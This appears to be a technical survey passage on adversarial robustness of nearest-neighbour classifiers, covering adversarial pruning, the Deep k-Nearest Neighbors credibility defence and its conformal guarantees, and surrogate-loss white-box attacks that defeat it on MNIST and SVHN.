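3. Keep all the marked examples and as many others as possible, such that no two remaining examples with different labels lie within r of each other. Run ordinary 1-NN on what is left.

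The experiments used strict settings. With 2,000 training examples, the first step looks at 157 neighbours and requires more than 95% of them to agree. The algorithm is still a 1-NN classifier, because it uses the 157 neighbours only to choose which training examples to keep.

The method has a guaranteed radius of at least r − 2τ, where τ is a small margin. The guarantee holds with high probability for inputs in dense regions, provided that η stays clearly above or clearly below ½ throughout a neighbourhood slightly wider than r. Unlike ordinary 1-NN, the method can therefore tolerate some label noise.

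On Halfmoon and Abalone, robust 1-NN had higher accuracy under white-box attack than ordinary 1-NN and two adversarially trained versions of it, at every perturbation budget. On the digits 1 and 7, it did slightly worse at small budgets and better at large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data relative to the number of features. But one of their white-box attacks moved the input in a straight line and the other used FGSM on a smooth substitute, and neither method reliably finds the smallest adversarial change.

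### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues simplified the idea and tested it with their exact attack. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. Any classifier can then use the pruned set.

To find which examples to remove, the method builds a graph with one node per training example and connects two nodes if their labels differ and their distance is at most 2r. It then deletes nodes until no connections remain. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the smallest set of nodes to delete. For three or more classes, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many nodes as necessary.

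Yang and colleagues measured the average l-infinity radius of 1-NN before and after each defence. These are six of their nine two-class datasets:

| Dataset | Radius of ordinary 1-NN | Adversarial training | Robust 1-NN | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.035 | × 0.83 | × 4.69 | × 4.69 |
| Forest cover type | 0.066 | × 0.61 | × 4.38 | × 4.38 |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | × 1.05 | × 2.00 | × 2.78 |
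| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.029 | × 0.90 | × 1.93 | × 2.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 0.075 | × 0.83 | × 1.05 | × 1.19 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 | × 0.88 | × 1.06 | × 1.39 |

Pruning increased the radius on all nine datasets, by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. The gains are largest on tabular data, where examples with different labels often lie close together. On images of the digits 1 and 7, each compressed to 25 numbers, the radius rose only from 0.070 to about 0.097. These radii are averaged over correctly classified inputs only, so they do not measure how much pruning reduces accuracy.

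Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets, probably because it adds copies of training examples that have been moved towards the other class. This brings examples with different labels closer together, whereas pruning leaves them further apart.

Of the two pruning methods, Robust 1-NN is designed to be robust where the Bayes-optimal classifier is. Yang and colleagues' method instead targets the r-optimal classifier, which they define as the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at budget r. The two target classifiers can differ when, for example, a strip of class 0 narrower than 2r runs through a large region of class 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels the strip correctly, but an attacker can push any input in the strip out of it and push nearby class 1 inputs into it. If the strip contains few inputs, the r-optimal classifier labels the whole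 region 1, including the strip.

Yang and colleagues argue that pruning approximates this classifier when the training set represents the distribution well, but they do not prove that it converges. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) showed that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can achieve robust consistency when combined with adversarial pruning, meaning that their robust accuracy approaches the best possible value as the training set grows. Because robust consistency describes only the limit, it does not determine how many examples a given level of robustness requires.

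### Data on low-dimensional surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study the opposite case, in which every label is certain. They model each class as a low-dimensional surface, and the surfaces of different classes do not touch. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but handwriting can vary in far fewer ways, so the surface of all possible 7s may have a much lower dimension, m.

Let 2R be the smallest distance between the surfaces of two classes, and suppose that every point on a surface lies within δ of a training example of its own class. The theorem states that 1-NN is right at every point within ε of the surfaces if

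δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

The proof starts with an attacked input q that lies within ε of a point p on its class's surface. A training example of the right class lies within δ of p, so it is within ε + δ of q. Every example of another class is at least 2R − ε from q. The classifier labels q correctly if ε + δ ≤ 2R − ε, which is the condition above. The argument works in any norm, as long as the classifier uses the same norm.

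The condition does not depend on the number of pixels. Adding pixels gives an attacker more directions that lead off the surface, but the long Voronoi cells of 1-NN extend in those directions too. An idealised form of adversarial training, which guarantees the right label only within R of each training example, needs δ ≤ R − ε, half the spacing that 1-NN allows. On two parallel flat sheets of dimension m, it therefore needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training examples as 1-NN.

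Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the result with two flat two-dimensional sheets at distance 2, covered by 450 training examples with δ = 1. As they added dimensions to the surrounding space, attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded with smaller changes. 1-NN labelled all the altered inputs correctly, at every size of change and in every dimension tested, but the attacks targeted the network, not 1-NN. For flat sheets the condition relaxes to δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), which here guarantees that 1-NN is robust only up to ε = 0.75.

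*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, by the same two researchers, applies the geometry to networks. During training, the attacker may move each example anywhere within its Voronoi cell, without a fixed budget. On MNIST, the resulting network kept 76.3% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network trained with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of training performed equally well on average across budgets. The tests used only the FGSM and BIM attacks.

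### Is real data dense enough?

We can test the sampling premise on MNIST by setting ε to 0. If the training images covered the surfaces as densely as the theorem requires, 1-NN would label every unaltered test image correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that it mislabelled 3.41%. Either the class surfaces touch or the training images are too sparse, so the guarantee does not apply.

Collecting more data is a slow way to fix this. On the two flat sheets, reducing δ from 1 to 0.5 raised the number of examples needed from 450 to 1,682, and reducing it to 0.25 raised it to 6,498. Each halving multiplies the number by about 2^m. With the regular grid that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use, a flat surface 4δ wide in each direction needs 8 examples if m = 2 and about 100 million if m = 10.

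The dimension of the surface also affects how close the wrong classes are. Amsaleg and co-authors (2017) attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers and, according to Wang and colleagues, showed that attacks become more effective as the intrinsic dimension of the data grows. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary.

A simple calculation suggests why nearest neighbours are less robust in higher dimensions. On an evenly sampled surface of dimension m, the number of training examples within distance t of an input grows as t^m. Suppose the nearest example has the right label and is at distance 1, and the nearest wrong-class example is the hundredth neighbour. The wrong-class example is then at distance 100^(1/m), which is 10 for m = 2 but only 1.26 for m = 20. The triangle bound certifies a radius of half the difference between the two distances, which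 is 4.5 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

These findings are compatible with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Extra pixels do not reduce robustness once the training examples cover the surfaces, but the number of examples needed to cover them grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

The MNIST result of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell looks much better than this. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on images that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but the attack had again targeted the network. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead moved images away from neighbours of the true class and towards neighbours of other classes, they did fool nearest neighbours, though some of the altered digits began to resemble the new class. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated that the exact robust accuracy of 1-NN is only 72.94% even at a budget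 of 0.1.

### Class separation as a ceiling

The distance between classes limits the robustness of every classifier, however much data it has. If two inputs with different true labels are 2r apart, their midpoint is at distance r from both. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it cannot match the true label of each input everywhere within distance r of that input.

Yang and colleagues use a version of this argument to show that the regions where a classifier is robust at radius r must lie at least 2r apart. The argument also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for a whole dataset. Suppose we pair examples that conflict, meaning they have different labels and are at most 2r apart, so that no example belongs to two pairs. Every classifier will fail to be robustly correct on at least one example in each pair. With two classes, the largest number of such pairs equals the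 smallest number of examples that pruning must remove. The share removed by pruning is therefore the lowest possible robust error on that set of examples, apart from ties at exactly 2r.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the l-infinity distances between classes in four image datasets. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the smallest distances were 3 to 7 times the usual perturbation budgets. On MNIST, where the paper gives the usual budget as 0.1, the closest images with different labels were 0.737 apart within the training set and 0.812 apart between the test and training sets. A classifier can be robust at both images in the closest training pair up to half the distance between them, or about 0.37, so class separation does not prevent robustness on these images at a budget of 0.1.

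Some datasets contain identical images with different labels, so their class separation is zero. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 4 such duplicates among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K and none in CIFAR-10. No classifier can label both copies correctly even without an attack, but at these rates the effect on accuracy is negligible. The true share may be higher, because a duplicate shows up only when the sample contains both copies. In general, the separation measured on a sample is never smaller than the separation across all possible images.

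The ceiling on robust accuracy is low at large budgets. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier gives that square one label, which is right for only one class. At this budget, no classifier, however it is defended, can have robust accuracy above the share of the largest class, which is about 11% on MNIST. The 78% that nearest neighbours kept in the experiment above therefore cannot be their robust accuracy.

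When the separation between classes is well above the attack budget, a robust classifier exists, but 1-NN need not be one. Suppose the training set has only two examples on a line, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10, and a new input of class A lies at 6. The classes are still at least 4 apart, yet 1-NN labels the new input B even without an attack. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for cases where an example lies closer to another class than to its own.

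Separation in l-infinity is also a weak sign of visual difference on MNIST, because two images of the same digit can be almost 1.0 apart due to a single pixel. Yang and colleagues note that when all features are binary, every pair of different inputs is exactly 1 apart in l-infinity, so this distance can't be used to distinguish similar inputs from dissimilar ones. This is one reason they compressed the images before pruning.

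The best boundary also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of two classes on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 3. The best boundary for l2 attacks stays at distance 1 from both spheres. In 784 dimensions, the best boundary for l-infinity attacks comes within an l2 distance of about 0.1 of the inner sphere. A classifier built for one norm can therefore be very fragile in the other.

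### The part of the risk that data cannot remove

When classes touch, some inputs always lie near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much error this causes. They subtract the ordinary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier from a classifier's error rate under the worst attack within an l2 budget r. This excess has two sources: the classifier's ordinary error beyond that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the share of inputs within r of a point that the classifier labels differently. The excess is always between half the sum of the two and the full sum.

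They then derive the minimax rate, the smallest excess that any method can guarantee over a whole family of distributions. Two numbers describe the family. The smoothness β limits how abruptly η can change, and α describes how rare inputs with η near ½ are: the probability that η lies within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. If β is the same in every direction and αβ is less than 1, the rate is, up to constant factors,

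n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term arises because the data are limited. The second does not depend on n, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it remains in the worst case even if the designer knows the distribution exactly. When αβ is greater than 1, the second term is proportional to r.

With one feature, β = 1 and α = ½, the rate is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). For r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03, and the first falls below it once n exceeds 1,000. After that, more data brings little improvement. With 784 features, the exponent of the first term is only −0.0019, so doubling the training set reduces that term by about 0.1%.

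Neither calculation applies directly to images. Inputs in the family fill the whole cube of possible values, while images occupy a small part of it. The family also allows inputs on opposite sides of the boundary to be arbitrarily close together. If a gap of more than 2r separates the classes and every label is certain, a classifier that knows the distribution can achieve zero adversarial error.

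The lower bound applies to every classifier, including kNN, but Zhang and colleagues reach it with a different method. They divide the input space into boxes, fit a polynomial to the labels in each box, and predict 1 where the polynomial is at least ½. In the example with β = 1 and r = 0.01, the best box width is of order 0.1, about ten times the attack radius. Averaging over a wide area keeps isolated mislabelled examples from creating pockets, as a large k does for kNN.

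They compared a version of this classifier with both pruning methods on 569 breast tumours, described by three measurements rescaled to between 0 and 1. Averaged over 17 budgets from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits of the data, the test error was 6.35% for the local polynomial classifier, 8.92% for kNN with adversarial pruning and 9.61% for robust 1-NN. Two adversarially trained networks had errors of 6.79% and 7.01%. The two nearest-neighbour methods had the highest errors at every budget, although such methods should work best on data with so few features.

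## Credibility: the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors defence and its claims

Certificates and pruning aim to keep a classifier's label correct under attack. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which also gives each prediction a credibility value. The value is low when the training data support no label well. Papernot and McDaniel expected adversarial examples to have low credibility, so that a system could recognise them even when it could not label them correctly.

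### The algorithm

DkNN uses a network that has already had ordinary training, with the output of every layer stored for each training example. For a new input x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run x through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training examples whose stored outputs are closest to that of x, and collect their labels. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. A hashing method speeds up the search by producing a shortlist of likely neighbours.
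3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity score α(x, j).
4. Compute the p-value of j, which is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as α(x, j). Each calibration score is the same count for a calibration example and its true label.
5. Predict the label with the largest p-value. The credibility is that p-value, and the confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

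The p-value in step 4 leaves out the 1 that the standard conformal formula adds to both the count and the number of calibration examples.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, on SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They used k = 75 neighbours per layer, with 750 calibration examples for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB. Their MNIST network has four layers, so each image has 300 neighbours.

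Suppose there are only ten calibration scores: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 60. A new image has 300 neighbours, of which 288 are labelled 3 and 12 are labelled 8.

| Candidate label | Disagreeing neighbours | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other digit | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is 3, with a confidence of 1 and a credibility of 0.3. Although 96% of the neighbours agree, the credibility is low because seven of the ten calibration images had fewer disagreeing neighbours.

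A label with fewer disagreeing neighbours never has a lower p-value. Apart from ties, DkNN therefore predicts the label with the most votes across all layers, which is how Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe it in *AdvKNN*. The calibration set affects only the confidence and the credibility.

Both measures come from earlier work on conformal prediction. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least, say, 5%. In one of their examples, their predictor labelled a handwritten 6 as a 4 with 98.93% confidence but only 1.43% credibility. The image was so unusual that every label looked unlikely, including 4. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs and concentrated on credibility.

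### Why an attack should lower credibility

The argument for DkNN follows an adversarial example through the network:

1. The altered image still resembles its true class, so its neighbours in the earliest representation belong to that class.
2. The network gives it a wrong label, so its neighbours in the last representation belong to the wrong class.
3. Some layer must therefore have moved it from right-class neighbours to wrong-class neighbours.
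4. The layers before and after that move support different labels, so every label has many neighbours against it.
5. Few calibration examples have so many disagreeing neighbours, so every p-value is low, and so is the credibility.

For example, suppose an attacker alters a 3 so that the network labels it 8, and the neighbours are as follows:

| Layer | Neighbours that are 3s | Neighbours that are 8s |
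|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 55 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 140 | 160 |

The score is 140 for label 8 and 160 for label 3. Both are higher than every calibration score in the earlier example, so all p-values and the credibility are 0. The confidence is 1, so confidence alone cannot reveal the attack.

To avoid such a conflict, an attacker would have to match the wrong class at the first layer too, before later layers can magnify a small change. Papernot and McDaniel therefore expected successful attacks to change what the image shows.

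They found some support for steps 3 and 4 by counting the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell from the first layer to the last for both clean and adversarial images, but adversarial images had more labels among their neighbours at the lower layers.

The first step is not always true. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels mislabel some unaltered images, and an attack can move an image to wrong-class neighbours at the first layer that DkNN examines. If 70 of the first-layer neighbours in the example and all the neighbours at later layers were 8s, label 8 would have a score of 5 and a p-value of 0.5, higher than the credibility of the clean image above.

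If clean images are hard to classify, their neighbours' labels often disagree, so the calibration scores are high and a conflict between layers does not stand out. DkNN also adds up the disagreements from all layers, so a label can have a high p-value without support at every layer. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, note that an attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours to have the wrong label.

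### Results against standard attacks

Papernot and McDaniel tested the plain network and DkNN on the same adversarial examples. The FGSM and BIM budgets are in l-infinity, while the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the l2 size of the change. The last two columns give the share of images classified correctly:

| Dataset | Attack | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.2% | 99.1% |
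| MNIST | FGSM, 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | None | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | FGSM, 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | None | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

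DkNN barely reduces accuracy on clean images and improves it under all three attacks tested. It recovers some true labels because an adversarial image's neighbours in the first layers often still belong to the original class. However, none of the attacks was adaptive, since they targeted the plain network and didn't take the neighbours into account.

DkNN's high accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack is also partly due to how that attack works. Papernot and McDaniel set its margin to zero, so it could stop as soon as the wrong label was barely ahead. They found that its adversarial examples had fewer neighbours with the network's wrong label than the other attacks' examples did, and think this is why DkNN often recovered the true label.

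Against BIM, DkNN still mislabelled 83.2% of MNIST images and 86.4% of traffic signs. Even against FGSM, its error on MNIST was 45.1%, compared with the 17.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues achieved with adversarial training at the same perturbation size, though on a different network. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that the error rate remains high, and they base their case for DkNN more on the low credibility it assigns to adversarial inputs than on its accuracy.

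The results look better when measured by credibility. Most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the plain network often gave its wrong labels a softmax output above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. When an adversarial example had high credibility, DkNN had often recovered its true label.

Credibility was also low on unusual images that no attacker had made. It averaged 6% on images of letters given to the MNIST system and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, compared with softmax outputs of 33% and 31%. For the SVHN system, it averaged 15% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 18% on rotated house numbers, compared with softmax outputs of 52% and 33%.

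Papernot and McDaniel use diagrams to show the credibility of adversarial examples. They do not choose a threshold for rejecting inputs or calculate how many adversarial and clean inputs such a threshold would reject.

### The guide-image attack

Papernot and McDaniel also designed an adaptive attack that assumes the attacker knows the training set. It builds on Sabour and co-authors' feature adversaries method. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this method as making an image's internal features match those of another image, within an l-infinity budget.

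For each image x, the attacker picks a guide image g, which is the image of a different class whose first-layer features are closest to those of x. The attacker then looks for the altered image x′ that solves:

minimise ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(g)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in l-infinity,

where f₁ is the output of the first layer. Each later layer takes its input from the layer before, so if the first-layer features match exactly, all later features match as well. The altered image then has the same neighbours as the guide image at every layer.

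An approximate match guarantees much less, because later layers can magnify the remaining difference, just as they magnify an ordinary adversarial change. Sitawarin and Wagner consider the attack's requirement too strict, because the attacker can win the vote without matching the features of any particular image.

The attack changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images at a budget of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel inspected a sample of the successful images and found that each was either ambiguous or altered so much that it showed a different digit. They concluded that the attacks they considered often have to change an image's meaning to succeed.

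The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The attack pulls each image towards a real image of another class, so the results tend to resemble that class. Another attack might change the outcome of the vote with less visible changes to the image. Later white-box attacks that replace the vote with a smooth function succeed far more often than this one.

The paper's results also show that the guide-image attack is far from the worst case. BIM, which was not designed to defeat the defence, left DkNN with 16.8% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.25. Those images are also within a budget of 0.3, so DkNN's robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 16.8%, even though the guide-image attack succeeded on only 19.6% of images. On SVHN, BIM left DkNN with 17.9% accuracy using half the budget of the guide-image attack.

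The guide-image attack would still matter if its images had higher credibility than BIM's, but Papernot and McDaniel report only how often the prediction changed. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and also measured credibility. With an l-infinity budget of 0.2, DkNN's accuracy under the attack was 88.91%, and the successful images had a mean credibility of 0.08. Under a version that penalised the l2 size of the change, accuracy was only 16.02%, with a mean l2 change of 3.46 and a mean credibility of 0.02. The attack could change most predictions, but the low credibility would have exposed many of the altered images.

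### Is a norm a good definition of the threat?

Papernot and McDaniel concluded from the ambiguous images that a limit on the norm of the perturbation is a poor definition of the threat, since some images within the limit look like a different digit to a person. They suggested a measure closer to human perception, perhaps one used to judge image compression. They saw less of a problem with malware, where running an altered program in a virtual machine can show whether it is still malicious.

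Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, including Papernot, tested this concern with human labels in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered 100 MNIST images to try to change the digit people saw. They counted an attempt as successful if at least about 70% of the people labelling the image agreed on a new digit.

| l-infinity budget | Success of automated changes | Success of manual changes |
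|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a classifier can be too stable. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network certified to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images at this budget. On the manually altered images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept the old label after the digit had changed.

For large budgets on MNIST, these results support Papernot and McDaniel's concern. They do not cover the SVHN budget of 0.1, where the guide-image attack had most of its success, and they do not show that DkNN's errors under BIM were justified. An image that still clearly shows a 3 is an adversarial example if DkNN labels it 8, whichever distance measure we use.

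A better distance measure is also hard to find. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### What the conformal theorem guarantees

Refusing inputs with low credibility is a statistical test of whether an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Conformal prediction controls how often this test refuses clean inputs (false alarms), but not how often it refuses adversarial ones (its power).

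By the coverage theorem, the p-value of a clean input's true label is at most t with probability at most t. Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it can't be lower than the p-value of the true label. It follows that

P(credibility ≤ t) ≤ t,

which is the guarantee that Gammerman and Vovk state. For example, refusing every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less refuses at most 5% of clean inputs on average.

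The 1 missing from DkNN's p-value weakens this guarantee slightly. With n calibration examples, a rule that refuses inputs with credibility below t can refuse up to a fraction t + 1/(n + 1) of clean inputs. The extra term is 0.13 percentage points when n = 750, but it would be 9 points with the ten scores in the example above.

Like coverage, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only on average over calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms. With 750 calibration examples and no tied scores, a threshold of 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate between about 8% and 12% for roughly 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these sometimes have lower power.

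Measurements on clean images fit the theorem. In Sitawarin and Wagner's version of DkNN, refusing inputs with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean MNIST images from 98.83% to 91.15%. The correctly classified images that the system refused therefore made up 7.68% of all the images. Even if it also refused every image it misclassified, it would refuse 8.85% in total, within the 10% that the theorem allows.

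Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 rejected far more clean inputs, 47.54% of them. Papernot and McDaniel found that most adversarial examples have a credibility below 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a usable defence because almost half of clean inputs can fall below 0.5 too.

Even a low credibility threshold produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are adversarial, and refusing inputs with credibility below 0.1 catches all of them but also excludes 10% of clean inputs. About 91% of the refused inputs would then be clean.

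Credibility is not the probability that a prediction is correct, although Papernot and McDaniel partly evaluate it as if it were. They group inputs by credibility and compare each group's credibility with its accuracy. Ideally, the two would match. But in Sitawarin and Wagner's experiment, clean images had an average credibility of 0.66, while DkNN labelled 98.83% of them correctly.

A follow-up paper, *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019), describes an ideal DkNN as one that gives correct predictions a credibility of 100% and wrong ones 0%. The theorem rules this out for clean MNIST images. With 750 calibration examples, on average at most 1 in 751 clean inputs can have a credibility of 0%, but DkNN mislabels about 7 in 751.

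Because the theorem holds for any nonconformity score, however poor, it gives no lower bound on power. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the choice of score strongly affects how informative the results are. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) gives the extreme case of a score that is the same for every example. Every p-value is then 1, so a test based on this score never rejects any input, clean or adversarial.

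The low credibility of letters and rotated digits shows that DkNN's score is much better than a constant. But those images were not chosen to defeat the score, and an attacker can search for images that do. If the search finds an altered image whose 300 neighbours all have the same wrong label, the score for that label is 0 and the credibility is 1, the maximum.

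## White-box attacks that replace the neighbour vote with a smooth function

DkNN's credibility value is useful only if an attacker cannot easily find altered images whose neighbours have the wrong label. Papernot and McDaniel searched for such images by pulling each image towards a single guide image. In March 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger attack that targets the neighbour vote.

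A neighbour vote has no usable gradient, so the attack replaces it with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls as more of the image's nearest training examples come from the wrong class. The attack minimises this function, then runs the real classifier on the altered image to check whether the label has changed. A poor surrogate therefore cannot produce a false success, but it can make the attack miss adversarial examples.

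### The 2019 attack

The attacker knows the network, the training set, k, the distance measure and the calibration set. The attack first chooses a wrong class and some training examples from it, called guide samples. On raw pixels, it chooses the wrong class whose average image is closest to the input and takes that class's nearest examples. For DkNN, it takes the 75 wrong-class examples whose first-layer features are closest to those of the input.

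The simplest surrogate would be the sum of squared distances from the altered image to the guide samples. But a kNN classifier's vote depends only on which training examples are among the k nearest, so moving closer to an example already in that set gains the attacker nothing.

Let T be the distance from the altered image x′ to its k-th nearest neighbour. An example gets a vote when its distance is at most T, so the vote drops from 1 to 0 in a single step as the distance passes T. Sitawarin and Wagner replace this step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

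σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−αu)), with α = 4.

For guide samples g₁ to g_m, the attack looks for the altered image that solves:

minimise Σ σ(‖gᵢ − x′‖ − T) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose T is 5.5 and a guide sample is at distance 6, so its term in the sum is σ(0.5) = 0.88. If the attack reduces the distance to 5.4, the term falls to 0.40, and it approaches 0 as the distance shrinks further. The slope of the curve is never zero, so gradient descent always has a direction to follow.

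Against DkNN, the attack's loss sums the same terms over all layers, using distances between features and a separate threshold for each layer. The guide-image attack matched only the first layer.

The true T changes as the image moves, but updating it requires a new neighbour search. To save time, the 2019 attack keeps T fixed at the average distance between a training example and its k-th nearest neighbour.

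### First results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with 75 neighbours per layer and compared their attack with the guide-image attack:

| Attack on DkNN | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Mean l2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.83% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Guide image | l-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Surrogate loss | l-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
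| Guide image | l2 of about 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Surrogate loss | l2 of about 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Surrogate loss | l2 kept small by a penalty | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the surrogate attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and Wagner note that the l-infinity changes usually spread over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning, so the resulting misclassifications are mostly real errors. Some of the l2 changes altered the digit itself, for instance by opening the loop that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

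The weakness of the guide-image attack explains part of the gap between 88.91% and 17.44%, since ordinary BIM had already come close to 17.44% at a budget of 0.25, though on a different copy of the network.

On raw pixels, the attack was much less effective. A kNN classifier kept 85.14% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.2, down from 95.74% on clean images. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that 0.2 may be too small a budget, or that l-infinity is a poor norm for attacking a classifier based on Euclidean distance. The attack may also be weak, since the exact robust accuracy of 1-NN is below 85.14% even at a budget of 0.1, although a larger k may make the classifier harder to fool.

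The results for credibility are mixed. In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, the altered images' neighbours in the first layer still mostly belonged to the correct class, while almost all their neighbours in the last layer belonged to the wrong one. This conflict, which Papernot and McDaniel had predicted, explains why most of the adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.1.

A threshold at that level still does not filter well. It lowers accuracy on clean images to 91.15% but lets through 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. If these percentages refer to the images that DkNN mislabelled, the system would accept a wrong label for about 23% of all images at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

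The attack did not optimise for credibility. It ran for 400 steps with a fixed threshold, and Sitawarin and Wagner did little to tune its settings. They expected that more guide samples, more steps or a smaller T might raise credibility.

### What the 2020 version changed

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, revised the attack to find smaller changes in l2. The new version solves:

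minimise Σ max{wᵢ(‖gᵢ − x′‖² − T²) + Δ, 0} + c‖x′ − x‖².

The weight wᵢ is 1 for a wrong-class guide sample and −1 for one of the correct class. A wrong-class sample adds to the loss until it is inside the threshold, and a correct-class sample adds to it until it is outside. The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change. The main improvements are as follows:

- The function max{u, 0}, known as ReLU, replaces the sigmoid. Sitawarin and Wagner had designed the sigmoid for cosine distance, which has a limited range. With Euclidean distance, its exponentials can become too large or too small for the computer to handle. The sigmoid is also almost flat far from the threshold. With α = 4, its slope is less than one hundred-millionth for a guide sample 5 units outside, so that sample exerts almost no pull. The ReLU term keeps pulling until the sample is inside and then stops.
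- Half of the guide samples now come from the correct class. The 2019 attack only moved towards wrong-class examples, while the new one also moves away from the correct-class examples that would outvote them.
- The attack recomputes T and the guide samples at regular intervals, every 20 steps in the kNN tests. As the image moves, the distance to its k-th neighbour changes and new correct-class examples come within range. A surrogate based on the starting position then no longer resembles the actual vote.
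- The attack runs several times, starting once from the original image and then from nearby training images of other classes. Features from a neural network create many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck before the label changes. A run that starts from a wrong-class image already has a wrong label and only has to reduce the distance to the original.

The small constant Δ, such as 0.00001, prevents ties between the two groups of guide samples. The attack also saves the smallest successful change it has found so far.

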